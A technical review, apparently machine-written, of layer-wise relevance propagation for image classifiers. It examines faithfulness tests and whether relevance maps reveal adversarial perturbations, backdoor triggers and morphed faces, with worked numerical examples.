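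Gibaru and Nyiri, who also devised relative LRP, have proposed a foundation for LRP that doesn't need root points. They treat relevance as a flow backwards through the network that must be conserved. Many flows meet this constraint, so they look for the one closest to a reference taken from the forward pass.

For z-plus, the reference consists of each input's share of a neuron's positive contributions. The shares for h₁ are 3.3 / 5.3 and 2.0 / 5.3, or p = (0.62, 0.38). If another flow divides the relevance of h₁ in shares q, its distance from the reference is the relative entropy

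Σᵢ qᵢ · log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

An even split between pixels 1 and 2 has a distance of about 0.03. The distance is zero only when q equals p, which is the z-plus rule. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that z-plus and alpha-beta are the unique solutions of problems of this kind. For LRP-0, the shares of h₁ are 2.54, 1.54 and −3.08. A negative share has no logarithm, so Gibaru and Nyiri extend relative entropy to signed values.

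The proofs assume a feed-forward network whose operations are smooth within separate regions, with boundaries that have no volume. This includes networks with ReLU and max pooling, as well as networks that send each input to one of several subnetworks, where the output can jump at the boundary. Earlier derivations covered a narrower class of networks.

The reference is also an assumption. For the classical rules, the solution is identical to the reference, because that makes the distance zero, the smallest possible value. Gibaru and Nyiri describe the rules as choices of a reference, and someone who found the choice of root arbitrary could object to the choice of reference for the same reason. The derivation adds a precise statement of the problem that each rule solves and a way to find new rules. For example, measuring the entropy over individual connections instead of each neuron's shares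 leads to a new rule that requires an iterative calculation.

The same framework confirms that the LRP-0 map can jump when a ReLU switches on or off, and shows that the z-plus map stays continuous there. On VGG16, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the other maps by 0.06% to 0.11%.

Gibaru and Nyiri also tested a rule in which more active neurons send a larger share of their relevance to the inputs that excite them. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, an image classifier whose hidden values can be negative, this rule was the most faithful of those they tested. But it credits evidence against the class, as does the alpha-beta setting of 0.5 and 0.5 that they tested earlier. In the example network, h₂ is 92% as active as h₁, so it would send 8% of its relevance, or about 0.18, to pixel 3. A rule can evidently do well in a faithfulness test despite this flaw.

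### Removing pixels

If a map accounts for a prediction, destroying the pixels with the highest relevance should quickly destroy the prediction. Bach and colleagues' pixel flipping tested this on handwritten digits, and Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs in 2015. As in Binder and colleagues' experiments, random colours replace the most relevant parts of the image first, here in squares of 9 × 9 pixels. The measure is the area over the curve of the falling score, instead of the area under it:

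AOPC = 1 / (L + 1) · Σₖ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k = 0, …, L

Here f is the score of the class the network originally predicted, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. The AOPC is the average over all images, and a larger value means the score fell sooner. With L = 100, the test replaces 15.7% of each image.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections, ImageNet and two sets of scene photographs, MIT Places and SUN397. They compared LRP with sensitivity maps, which show the size of the gradient, and with deconvolution, which passes a signal back through the network but discards negative values on the way. LRP did best on all three collections. Deconvolution came second. On SUN397, the sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. LRP's epsilon rule did slightly better than its alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1, but they had not tuned the parameters and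 expected the two rules to perform similarly after tuning.

LRP's heatmaps were also simpler. For ImageNet, their compressed image files averaged 13 KB, compared with 18 KB for deconvolution and 22 KB for sensitivity. Samek and colleagues count this in LRP's favour because a good map should highlight only what matters. But a simple map can still be wrong, and the removal test is stronger evidence. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, the AOPC rose with the network's accuracy during training, which fits the idea that the maps reflect what the network has learned.

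The result of such a test can depend on what replaces the pixels. In the example network, LRP-0, epsilon, alpha-beta, gamma and z-plus all rank pixel 1 first, then pixel 2, then pixel 3. The z-B and w-squared rules rank pixel 3 first, then pixel 1, then pixel 2. The table shows how the score for A changes from its original 6.3 if each removed pixel is set to 0, or to 2, the top of the range assumed for z-B:

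| Order of removal | Replacement | Score after each removal | AOPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4.73 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 26.3, 12, 0 | −4.85 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 18, 30, 10 | −9.78 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 0, 0, 10 | 2.23 |

When pixels are replaced with black, z-plus does well and z-B fails, and the result is reversed with white. Samek and colleagues used random colours to avoid favouring one kind of change. This reduces the problem, but the test then measures average damage. A removal test also checks only the order of the pixels, so LRP-0 and z-plus get identical results here even though LRP-0 gives pixel 3 a relevance of −20 and z-plus gives it zero.

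The main objection to removing pixels is that it creates unnatural images. A network trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained on ones covered in squares of random colour, so its score might fall because the images are unfamiliar rather than because the squares hide evidence. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* raises this concern about removal tests in general. Samek and colleagues' results also suggest that unfamiliar images matter. They attribute the poor sensitivity maps on SUN397 to the network having been trained on MIT Places, which made even the unaltered photographs unlike its training data. An image that is 15.7% random noise surely differs from the training data much more than those photographs did.

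The comparison with a random order partly answers this objection. Squares in random positions make an image just as unnatural, so if the score falls faster when the squares follow the map, their position must matter. The control is imperfect because noise on top of an object may create misleading edges and textures that noise on a plain background doesn't. Another test, called remove and retrain, replaces the most relevant pixels throughout the training set and trains a new network on the altered images. Such images are then normal input for the new network, but the maps were meant to explain the original network's predictions.

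Samek and colleagues also distinguish their test from adversarial attacks, which change the input in one carefully chosen direction. The test is meant to identify regions where almost any large change would ruin the prediction. LRP's success in this test is therefore evidence about which parts of the input the prediction depends on, but it doesn't show that the map would locate a small perturbation designed to mislead the network.

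### Scenes where the right region is known

CLEVR-XAI uses questions about computer-generated scenes to test explanations without creating unnatural images. Each of its 10,000 images shows three to ten simple objects on a grey surface, and a typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that draws the scene also records which pixels belong to the sphere, so researchers can check the explanation against the sphere's outline without altering the image or the network.

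The network combines four convolutional layers with a component that reads the question. It answered 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions correctly. The researchers evaluated the maps for the correct answers with two measures. Mass accuracy is the share of a map's total that lies on the right object. If that object contains n pixels, rank accuracy is the share of the n highest-ranked pixels that lie on it. The object covers about 2.6% of the image on average, so a uniform map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

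| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z-plus, with z-B in the first layer | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Z-plus in all layers | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

The first row is the combination that deep Taylor decomposition recommends, and it did best of the ten methods in the study. For answers the network predicted with near certainty, its mass accuracy rose to 0.90. On more complicated questions, such as those comparing two objects, it was still 0.82 for the objects that the question singled out. Using the epsilon rule in the last three layers made little difference or slightly lowered the results. Using it in all fully connected layers was consistently worse, and using it everywhere did "very poorly", although the paper gives no figure.

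Epsilon's failure here is surprising because it had beaten alpha-beta in Samek and colleagues' removal test. The grey background may be part of the reason. The researchers had scaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, so this uninformative background was well above zero and could receive relevance under epsilon, as under gradient times input. They suspect that shifting the values to an average of zero would have improved gradient times input considerably. Integrated gradients, which lets the user choose the comparison image, had a mass accuracy of 0.27 with a black image and 0.71 with one of average colour. The ranking of the methods therefore partly reflects how well their comparison images suited these scenes.

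For each method, the researchers picked the settings that gave the best results on this benchmark, including how to combine the three colour channels. For LRP's mass accuracy, the best choice was to square the relevances before adding them, which favours concentrated maps. If an object has 10 pixels with a relevance of 2 each, and the background has 90 pixels with a relevance of 0.2 each, the object holds 53% of the relevance but 92% of the squared relevance. A mass accuracy of 0.85 therefore doesn't mean that 85% of the score came from the object. Rank accuracy doesn't have this problem, and LRP came first on that measure too.

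Some of the best evidence that the maps follow the prediction comes from wrong answers. The paper shows three colour questions that the network answered wrongly with high confidence. When the question was about a yellow ball, the network answered "brown", and the map highlighted a brown cylinder nearby. When it was about a purple cube, the network seemed to have used a blue one instead. In the third case, the map highlighted the correct red ball, but the network had apparently misclassified its colour as brown. The maps in the first two examples showed the source of the error, as an account of the prediction should. Three examples are too few to establish how often this happens, though, and these were ordinary mistakes on unaltered images.

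Sixt and Landgraf doubt that a high score on CLEVR-XAI shows that a map explains the answer. They trained the same kind of network, which reached 93.5% accuracy, and compared 1,000 z-plus maps. The highlighted region moved when they changed the question, but the map was visually unchanged when they explained a wrong answer to the same question. This problem also matters for misclassified images. They attribute the result to the network's design. The question enters before the final layers and is matched with features from every part of the image, so the right object already stands out in the activations. The map could pick up this match without reflecting how the final layers turned it into an answer. On this interpretation, CLEVR-XAI is good evidence that the maps show which part of the image the network used, but weaker evidence that they show why it gave one answer rather than another.

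### Shortcuts that maps have revealed

Researchers have also used relevance maps to find classifiers that gave correct answers based on irrelevant features. In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC photographs recognised horses by a source tag, a line of copyright text in the corner of the picture. Researchers call such a classifier a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's body language. Measuring accuracy on test images doesn't reveal the problem if those images carry the same tag.

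This case supports the view that a map can account for a prediction, because the map highlighted the tag, which nobody would have marked as part of a horse. A method that only outlined objects would have missed it. But the shortcut was unusually easy to recognise, because the tag was small, visible and separate from the animal. If a network relied on the colour of the light or the texture of the background, its map might still look reasonable.

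Looking through thousands of heatmaps one by one isn't practical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in the same work to group similar maps automatically. A cluster of horse pictures with relevance in one corner would suggest that the network uses a separate strategy for them. A person still has to inspect the clusters and decide which strategies are legitimate.

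Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They used small sets of artificial and real images in which a misleading feature almost always accompanied one class, with very few counterexamples. Most of the network repair methods they compared require labels showing which training images contain the misleading feature. They ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels based on SpRAy's clusters. The study found that SpRAy performed poorly when the features were complex or the counterexamples very rare. This is a serious limitation because ordinary testing is also most likely to miss shortcuts with few counterexamples.

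Repair methods based on explanations generally did better than the others in the study. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which doesn't need the labels, was the most consistent. It alters training images in ways that would change the network's decision, then adds the altered versions to the training data to remove the misleading correlation. Its success is therefore evidence for testing a network with changed images, rather than for relevance maps.

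## The view that the map exposes the perturbation

Like the copyright tag in the horse pictures, an adversarial perturbation determines the network's answer but means nothing to a person. If a heatmap reflects what drove the decision, an attack that changes the decision should also change the heatmap. A person might be able to see that change, or it might only be detectable as a statistical difference between the heatmaps of attacked and clean images.

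In *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) give two reasons to expect a perturbation to show in the gradient map. Attackers limit the change to the image but not the resulting change to its gradient map. Also, the most influential pixels should lie on the object when a photograph is classified correctly, but may not when it is misclassified. They also erased the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients from perturbed images, and the success rate of three attacks fell from 100% to between 64% and 67%. Without a comparison in which randomly chosen pixels are erased, it is unclear how much of this drop came from choosing the pixels with the largest gradients.

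*Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) measures how much an LRP map changes under attack by the share of top-ranked pixels that the clean and attacked images' maps have in common. If 60 of the top 100 pixels stay the same, the value is 0.6. This measure requires the original image, which someone checking a suspicious photograph usually doesn't have, so a detector has to recognise an attacked image's map without a clean one for comparison.

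### Cats, dogs and two attacks

Klawikowska and colleagues tried a diffuse and a local attack on the same network. They trained VGG16 on 8,000 photographs of cats and dogs, each 112 × 112 pixels, and computed LRP maps with preset A and the flat rule in the first layer. For the diffuse attack, they used FGSM and raised its strength until the label changed, and for the local one, they used the one-pixel attack.

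In the main example from Klawikowska and colleagues, the network recognises a cat, and each attack makes it classify the image as a dog with high confidence. FGSM nearly reversed the colours of the map. The researchers attribute this to the attack's full knowledge of the network, but a change of sign in the top layers could produce the same picture. After the one-pixel attack, the relevance was concentrated on the altered pixel, one of 12,544 in the image. They report similar effects for the other images.

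The network's accuracy was 85.80% on 2,000 clean test images, 58.37% on a test set extended with FGSM images, and 64.62% on one extended with one-pixel images. These drops mostly reflect how many perturbed images each set contained. The FGSM set had 2,940 images in total. If the network classified the same 1,716 clean images correctly and every added image wrongly, its accuracy would be 1,716 / 2,940, or 58.37%, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation for the 2,660 images of the one-pixel set gives 64.51%, which is three correct images short of the reported figure. The researchers evidently added only successful attacks, so the accuracies don't show how often an attack succeeded or how often a map revealed it.

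They then added perturbed images to the training set and continued training. The retrained networks reached 84.15% on the FGSM set and 86.09% on the one-pixel set. But the attacks in those sets targeted the original network, so these figures don't show how well the retrained networks would resist new attacks.

The maps of the retrained networks are more informative. For the one-pixel attack, the map looked much as it had before the attack, and the altered pixel no longer stood out. This fits the claim well, since the spot appeared only when the pixel decided the answer. For FGSM, the map remained noisy and unlike the original even though the label was now correct. Klawikowska and colleagues attribute this to the noise in the images used for retraining. A disturbed map can therefore accompany a correct answer, at least in a network trained on perturbed images.

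An odd map also doesn't prove that an image was attacked. In one of the study's unaltered photographs, the map focused mostly on text printed over a picture of a cat. In another, it highlighted only the bars in front of a dog, because most of the training pictures with bars showed dogs. Someone looking for attacks would have to tell such maps from those of perturbed images, and the study doesn't measure how often people can do this. Klawikowska and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that they support only qualitative conclusions.

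They also plotted the relevances from the network's last layer in two dimensions, so that images with similar relevances lay close together. Most of the successfully attacked images lay where the cat and dog images overlapped. This suggests that relevance may help predict which images are easy to attack, which is a different task from recognising an attack that has already happened.

### Relevance under noise

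Raulf, Däubener and colleagues (2021), in *SmoothLRP*, looked for a measurable trace of the perturbation instead of a visible one. Their method makes 50 copies of an image, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each, and computes an LRP map for every copy. Averaging the maps gives a smoother explanation. The detector uses how much each pixel's relevance varies across the maps, because this variance was consistently higher for perturbed images than for clean ones. Raulf and colleagues suspected that the noise disrupts a finely tuned perturbation, so relevance would vary most at the pixels that matter to the wrong label.

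They set a threshold for the average variance using 20 images and their perturbed versions. Then they ran PGD against VGG16 on 300 ImageNet photographs, and 253 of the attacks succeeded. The threshold flagged 138 of these, or 55%. For each flagged image, they turned the 1,000 highest-variance pixels white and repeated this until the label changed. This restored the correct label for 44 images, or 32% of those flagged and 17% of all successful attacks.

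Raulf and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and without one the 55% is hard to interpret. A detector that flagged 55% of all images at random would catch about as many attacks. The restored labels are stronger evidence that the variance is related to the perturbation, but the researchers did not test whether whitening random pixels might also disrupt the attack. They describe the results as preliminary because the dataset was small.

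The choice of rule raises a further problem. Raulf and colleagues used the epsilon rule in every layer with ε = 10⁻⁹, which is practically LRP-0. In a ReLU network such as VGG16, the relevance of pixel i is then its value xᵢ times its gradient gᵢ. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and we treat the noise on a pixel as independent of that pixel's gradient, the variance of its relevance is

Var(Rᵢ) = xᵢ² · Var(gᵢ) + σ² · E[gᵢ²]

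where E[gᵢ²] is the average squared gradient. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, and its gradient has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 across the copies. The variance is 0.25 × 1 + 0.0025 × 5, or about 0.26, and 95% of it comes from changes in the gradient.

The signal therefore reflects only the size and instability of the gradient. It could still be useful, because perturbed images may lie where the gradient is unusually unstable. But it isn't evidence that rules that depart from the gradient, such as gamma or z-plus, would also reveal the attack. The variance also grows with the scale of the relevances (doubling them all quadruples it), so an attack that produces a very large logit could raise the variance without changing the pattern of the map.

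Raulf and colleagues also found that the network's predictions varied more for perturbed images than for clean ones. A detector could use that variation without computing any maps, and they did not test whether adding relevance improves detection. *PASA* (2024), a later detector, measures how both predictions and attributions change under noise.

### Relevance inside the network

Other detectors use a trained classifier. Wang and colleagues trained five convolutional networks to tell clean images from perturbed ones: one on LRP maps, three on maps from other attribution methods, and one on the images themselves. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, makes the final decision. *TextShield* (2023) similarly uses LRP as one of four sub-detectors for manipulated sentences, while *ML-LOO* (2019) uses a different attribution method. When LRP is only one of several components,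 a good overall detection rate doesn't show how much it contributed.

LRP also assigns relevance to hidden neurons and the connections between them, so a trace of the perturbation need not be visible in the pixels. *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) uses the alpha-beta rule to compute the relevance passed along every connection, then builds a graph from the connections with the largest 1% of values. Each neuron's degree in this graph is the number of its outgoing connections minus the number of its incoming ones. One of the paper's two detectors compares these degrees with those of earlier images that the network assigned to the same class.

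Suppose a neuron's degree was 6, 7 and 8 in three clean images and 2, 3 and 4 in three perturbed ones. If its degree in a new image is 6, the average distance is 1 from the clean values and 3 from the perturbed values. The detector adds up these average distances over many neurons and divides the clean total by the perturbed total. A low ratio, such as the 1/3 in this example, means the image is probably clean. The other detector is a logistic regression, which also uses the relevance of the connections near the output and a measure of how central each neuron is in the graph.

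Both groups argue that their detectors are hard to attack because part of the calculation has no derivative. In Nwaigwe and colleagues' method, this part is the step that discards 99% of the connections, and in Wang and colleagues' method it is the random forest. But the one-pixel attack needs only the network's outputs, not derivatives. An adaptive attacker could also replace the step that has no derivative with a smooth approximation while designing the perturbation. The argument gives a reason to expect that attacks will be harder, but only testing an adaptive attack could show how much harder.

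The most detailed figures for an LRP-based detector come from a paper on a competing method, *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026). It compares its detector with CIGA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024. CIGA uses LRP to find the neurons that matter for clean images, learns their normal pattern, and flags departures from it. NeuroTrace records activations and the weights between them instead of using LRP, and it learns from both clean and perturbed images.

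| Attack on CIFAR-10 | CIGA | NeuroTrace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 99.49% | 99.75% |
| PGD | 90.09% | 99.75% |
| APGD (a stronger PGD variant) | 90.01% | 99.75% |
| SPSA (black-box) | 93.56% | 98.89% |
| SIT (black-box) | 95.62% | 98.33% |
| Square (black-box) | 94.16% | 98.61% |

Ben Hmida and Khan call these figures detection rates, but they may be overall accuracies. NeuroTrace's 99.75% for FGSM equals its accuracy when trained on all six attacks, whereas it detected 99.50% of the FGSM images. If CIGA's figures are also accuracies, and half of the test images were clean, its false-alarm rate for PGD could be between zero and about 20%.

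Ben Hmida and Khan do report results for NeuroTrace at a fixed false-alarm rate. When it was trained on one attack at a time and allowed to flag 1% of clean images, it caught 91% of FGSM images and 90.5% of PGD images. Even a 1% false-alarm rate may be too high if attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 images were perturbed with FGSM, such a detector would catch 91 of them and raise 999 false alarms.

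The perturbations were also unusually large, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Smaller perturbations might be harder to detect. Ben Hmida and Khan did not test adaptive attacks, which they name as a crucial next step. The comparison is evidence that the hidden relevances of perturbed images differ from those of clean ones, but also that plain activations and weights can distinguish the two at least as well.

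### Backdoor triggers

In a backdoor attack, the change to the image is usually confined to a small region. The attacker adds images containing a pattern, called a trigger, to the training data, so that the network learns to associate the trigger with a class the attacker chose. The network then classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns that class to any image containing the trigger.

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, used LRP to find altered training images. They put a 3 × 3 pixel yellow-green sticker on 32 × 32 pixel pictures of "speed limit 50" signs and relabelled the pictures "speed limit 80". After training a small network on these data, they computed LRP maps for all the images labelled "80" and divided the maps into two groups by similarity. Their similarity measure ignores shifts and rotations,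 so it can group maps together even if the sticker is in different places.

The table compares this method with activation clustering, which groups images by the activations of a hidden layer. A false alarm is a clean image that the method flags as altered.

| Altered share of the class | Found from maps | False alarms from maps | Found from activations | False alarms from activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
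| 33% | 99.9% | 0% | 90.8% | 3.3% |
| 15% | 100% | 0% | 99.3% | 27.5% |
| 10% | 92.9% | 0% | 96.2% | 13.8% |
| 5% | 90.8% | 0.1% | 20.7% | 40.1% |
| 2% | 0% | 46.1% | 0% | 46.0% |

When a third of the class was altered, clustering the images themselves found only about half of the altered ones. The maps therefore revealed the alteration more clearly than the pixels did and, in most cases, more clearly than the activations did. But when only 2% of the class was altered, the method failed completely, although the trigger still worked on every test image. The two groups apparently reflected some other difference between the pictures. The method also assumes that the defender already knows which class to suspect.

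Schulth and colleagues also tested fainter stickers in a variant of the attack that leaves the labels correct but distorts some images of the target class, so that the network learns the trigger instead of the sign. With a third of the class altered, the maps exposed 99% of the altered images when the sticker changed pixel values by 128 brightness levels, 74% at 64 levels and 58% at 32 levels. The attack's success rate fell further, from 99% to 78% and then 26%. This fits the view that the map follows the decision, because the maps exposed fewer altered images as the trigger had less influence on the network.

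Detecting a trigger is still easier than detecting a single adversarial example. The network has learned to treat the trigger as a feature of the class, and the detector can compare hundreds of images that share it. Someone checking one perturbed photograph has no such group to compare it with.

### Morphed faces

A morphed face combines photographs of two people so that both can pass as the person in the picture, for example at an automated border gate. Morphing often leaves local artefacts, such as odd edges around the eyes or nose. In *Focused LRP*, Seibold, Hilsmann and Eisert (2021) trained a network to recognise morphs and asked whether LRP could point a human inspector to these artefacts. The network missed 4.9% of morphs and wrongly flagged 2.6% of genuine faces. These error rates are the network's, since LRP only explains its decisions.

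Plain LRP was often a poor guide to where the artefacts were. The researchers used a composite like preset B, with the flat rule in the first two layers. When the network misclassified a morph or gave an uncertain output, most of the relevance usually fell on regions without visible artefacts. In one misclassified morph, the artefacts were around the left eye, but the map highlighted the right eye. Such a map may still be faithful, because a network that didn't detect an artefact may have based its output on other features.

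Focused LRP starts the backward pass from 49 neurons just below the classification layers, chosen because they respond strongly to morphs. In the displayed cases where the network missed a morph, focused LRP's maps highlighted the artefacts better than plain LRP's did. To test the methods on morphs that the network recognised, Seibold and colleagues replaced the pixels each method ranked as most relevant with those of an original photograph and recorded how the network's decision changed. Replacing the pixels ranked highest by sensitivity maps changed the decision most, followed by those from focused LRP and then plain LRP. Replacing focused LRP's pixels caused the largest drop in the activity of the morph-detecting neurons, but this test favours focused LRP because its maps start from those neurons.

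### Local and diffuse changes

Local changes seem easier to see in a heatmap, but they are not always visible. The altered pixel stood out in Klawikowska and colleagues' maps, and the sticker left a recognisable pattern in Schulth and colleagues' maps. In both cases, the change was strong and the network relied on it. However, LRP often missed the artefacts in morphed faces. When Schulth and colleagues made the sticker fainter without enlarging it, the maps became less useful, so a change's contrast and its influence on the network matter as well as its size.

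Of these studies, only Klawikowska and colleagues' used both a local and a diffuse attack on the same network. The local attack produced a bright spot on an otherwise unimportant part of the picture, which is suspicious in itself. The diffuse attack reversed the map's colours, a change that is much easier to recognise next to the original map. The measured evidence for diffuse perturbations comes from variances and hidden connections rather than from anything a person could see.

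A diffuse perturbation might still show up as a shape in the map. In *Heat and Blur*, Brama and Grinshpoun (2020) used contrastive maps, which compare the relevances of different classes to explain why one scored higher than the others. They show three perturbed ImageNet photographs whose maps resemble objects of the wrong class, even though it had little in common with the original class. They suggest that the attacks strengthened faint features of the wrong class that were already in the picture. If so, a viewer could learn what the network had mistaken the object for, even when the perturbation was diffuse. But three examples can't establish how often this happens, and Brama and Grinshpoun note that contrastive methods don't always produce the expected maps.

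## The view that the map stays on the object and misses the error

Brama and Grinshpoun saw objects of the wrong class in contrastive maps of perturbed photographs. In their ordinary LRP maps of such photographs, the strongest pixels still lay on the true object. Several researchers regard this as normal, arguing that under the common propagation rules, a map shows which pixels activated the network and depends very little on the class it explains. An attack that changes the predicted class but leaves the object in place would then barely change the map.

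### An attack on the example network

In the example network, as long as both hidden neurons are active, the margin between the two classes is simply A − B = h₁ − h₂ = x₁ − x₂. FGSM with an allowance of 0.06 therefore lowers pixel 1 by 0.06, raises pixel 2 by 0.06 and leaves pixel 3 alone. The input changes from (1.1, 1.0, 1.0) to (1.04, 1.06, 1.0), and the forward pass becomes:

h₁ = 3.12 + 2.12 − 4.0 = 1.24

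h₂ = 2.08 + 3.18 − 4.0 = 1.26

A = 3.72 + 2.52 = 6.24

B = 2.48 + 3.78 = 6.26

The network now chooses class B, by a margin of 0.02. The table gives the z-plus maps for both classes:

| Input | Class explained | Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | A (predicted) | 6.30 | 3.44 | 2.86 | 0 |
| Original | B | 6.20 | 3.14 | 3.06 | 0 |
| Attacked | A | 6.24 | 3.21 | 3.03 | 0 |
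| Attacked | B (predicted) | 6.26 | 2.97 | 3.29 | 0 |

The map of the predicted class changes from (3.44, 2.86, 0) to (2.97, 3.29, 0). Pixel 2 now has more relevance than pixel 1, but both values remain high and pixel 3 stays at zero. In a photograph with thousands of pixels, few viewers would notice such a change. Pixel 1's relevance falls by 0.47, but explaining class B instead of A on the unaltered input would already lower it by 0.30.

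The map describes B's score correctly, since pixels 1 and 2 supply all the positive contributions. But it accounts for the whole 6.26, while the decision depends on B's 0.02 lead over A. LRP-0 has the same problem in this small network. Its map of the predicted class goes from (14.3, 12.0, −20) to (12.48, 13.78, −20). Neither A's LRP-0 map nor B's explains the decision alone, but subtracting A's from B's after the attack gives (−1.04, 1.06, 0), which adds up to 0.02 and explains it exactly.

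### Nearly identical maps for different classes

Classes A and B share most of their evidence, so their maps should be similar. Similar maps for unrelated classes are harder to justify, but Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) reported them in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They used three off-the-shelf ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, with the z-B rule in the first layer and z-plus in all the others. For each photograph, they made separate maps for the three most probable classes and a fourth map for ten classes drawn at random from the top 100. The four maps were almost identical. In pictures of zebras and elephants together, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each showed both animals.

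LRP maps also failed to distinguish between hidden neurons. Gu and colleagues made maps for eight active neurons in the first fully connected layer of VGG16, using a picture that the network classified as a toyshop. The ordinary LRP maps were nearly the same for all eight, but a contrastive version linked individual neurons to a toy lion, a gorilla, a monkey and a panda. Covering the region that the contrastive map identified for a neuron usually reduced that neuron's activation more than the others'. The neurons therefore responded to different parts of the picture, which the ordinary maps did not show.

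These results come from applying the z-plus rule in every layer, including the fully connected layers near the output. Most composites use LRP-0 or epsilon in those layers, so the results may not apply to them.

### Masks or matrices

Gu and colleagues blame the ReLU masks and the pooling choices, which record which neurons were active and which had the largest value in each max-pooling block. Only these neurons receive relevance, and the forward pass determines which they are before anyone chooses a class to explain. Relevance for "zebra" and for "elephant" therefore travels through the same neurons to the same pixels. The researchers also consider whether the linear approximation in deep Taylor decomposition is responsible, but prove that including the higher-order terms leads to the same rules.

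The masks determine which pixels can receive relevance, but not how much. LRP-0 uses the same masks and pooling choices as z-plus, yet its maps differ more between classes. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) therefore reject the masks as the explanation and attribute the smaller differences between z-plus maps to the multiplication of non-negative numbers.

Under z-plus, each layer has a matrix of fractions, with one column for each upper neuron. Passing relevance through several layers means multiplying these matrices. No fraction is negative, so every column of the product is a weighted average of the first matrix's columns, and repeated averaging makes the columns more alike. Sixt and colleagues picture the columns as arrows spanning a cone that narrows with each multiplication until only one direction is left. The product then approaches a rank-one matrix, which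 turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map, so the class can change the map's brightness or sign but not its pattern.

The example network shows the narrowing after only two layers. For the original input, A sends 62% of its relevance to h₁ and B sends 42%, a gap of 20 percentage points. In the layer below, h₁ sends 62% of its relevance to pixel 1 and h₂ sends 42%. Pixel 1 therefore receives 0.62 × 0.62 + 0.38 × 0.42, or about 54%, of A's relevance and about 50% of B's. The gap is now 4 points, a fifth of its previous size. A third layer of this kind would reduce it to 0.8 points, and ten layers would reduce it to about a ten-millionth of the total relevance.

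The example is also evidence that the masks are not a full explanation. Both of its hidden neurons are active and it has no pooling, but the maps of the two classes still become more similar between the output and the input.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles to each other. Fully connected layers satisfy this. Convolutions converge more slowly because each neuron receives input from only a small patch, and 1 × 1 convolutions mix relevance only within a single position. The proof also assumes an infinite sequence of layers, so experiments are needed to show how far a real network converges.

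Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 images each for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer CIFAR-10 network. They replaced the relevances in an upper layer with two different sets of random numbers, passed each set down through the network, and measured the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 for identical patterns. Among the LRP rules, z-plus converged fastest, with a median similarity above 0.999999 in the small network. The usual alpha-beta setting, α = 2 and β = 1, also converged despite its negative fractions, but LRP-0 did not. With α = 5 and β = 4, convergence was weaker on VGG-16, but large values of α and β also made the maps noisy.

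Another test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. The measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and is 1 when they are identical. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the normalised z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

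Composites avoid only part of the problem. Sixt and colleagues tested LRP-0 in the dense layers with alpha-beta in the convolutions. On VGG-16, the maps responded to changes in the top layers, but mainly by becoming brighter or darker in whole regions. The finer details stayed the same because convergence began as soon as the alpha-beta rule was applied. On ResNet-50, the composite did not help because the network has a single dense layer, and the average pooling below it gives every position the same gradient. A composite might therefore show that an attack moved the evidence from one side of the picture to the other, but not which details within a region produced the new label.

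*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) agrees with Sixt and colleagues about the behaviour but disputes that non-negative matrices are its general cause. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, is similarly insensitive even though its matrices contain negative weights. The paper gives a broader explanation that covers both this method and z-plus, based on the alignment between an input and the attributions that reach it.

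### Randomising the weights

If the upper layers barely affect a map, randomising their weights should barely change it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test of this kind before anyone had proposed the matrix explanation. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the maps with the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A map that stays the same in these tests can't show what a network has learned. Gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly did.

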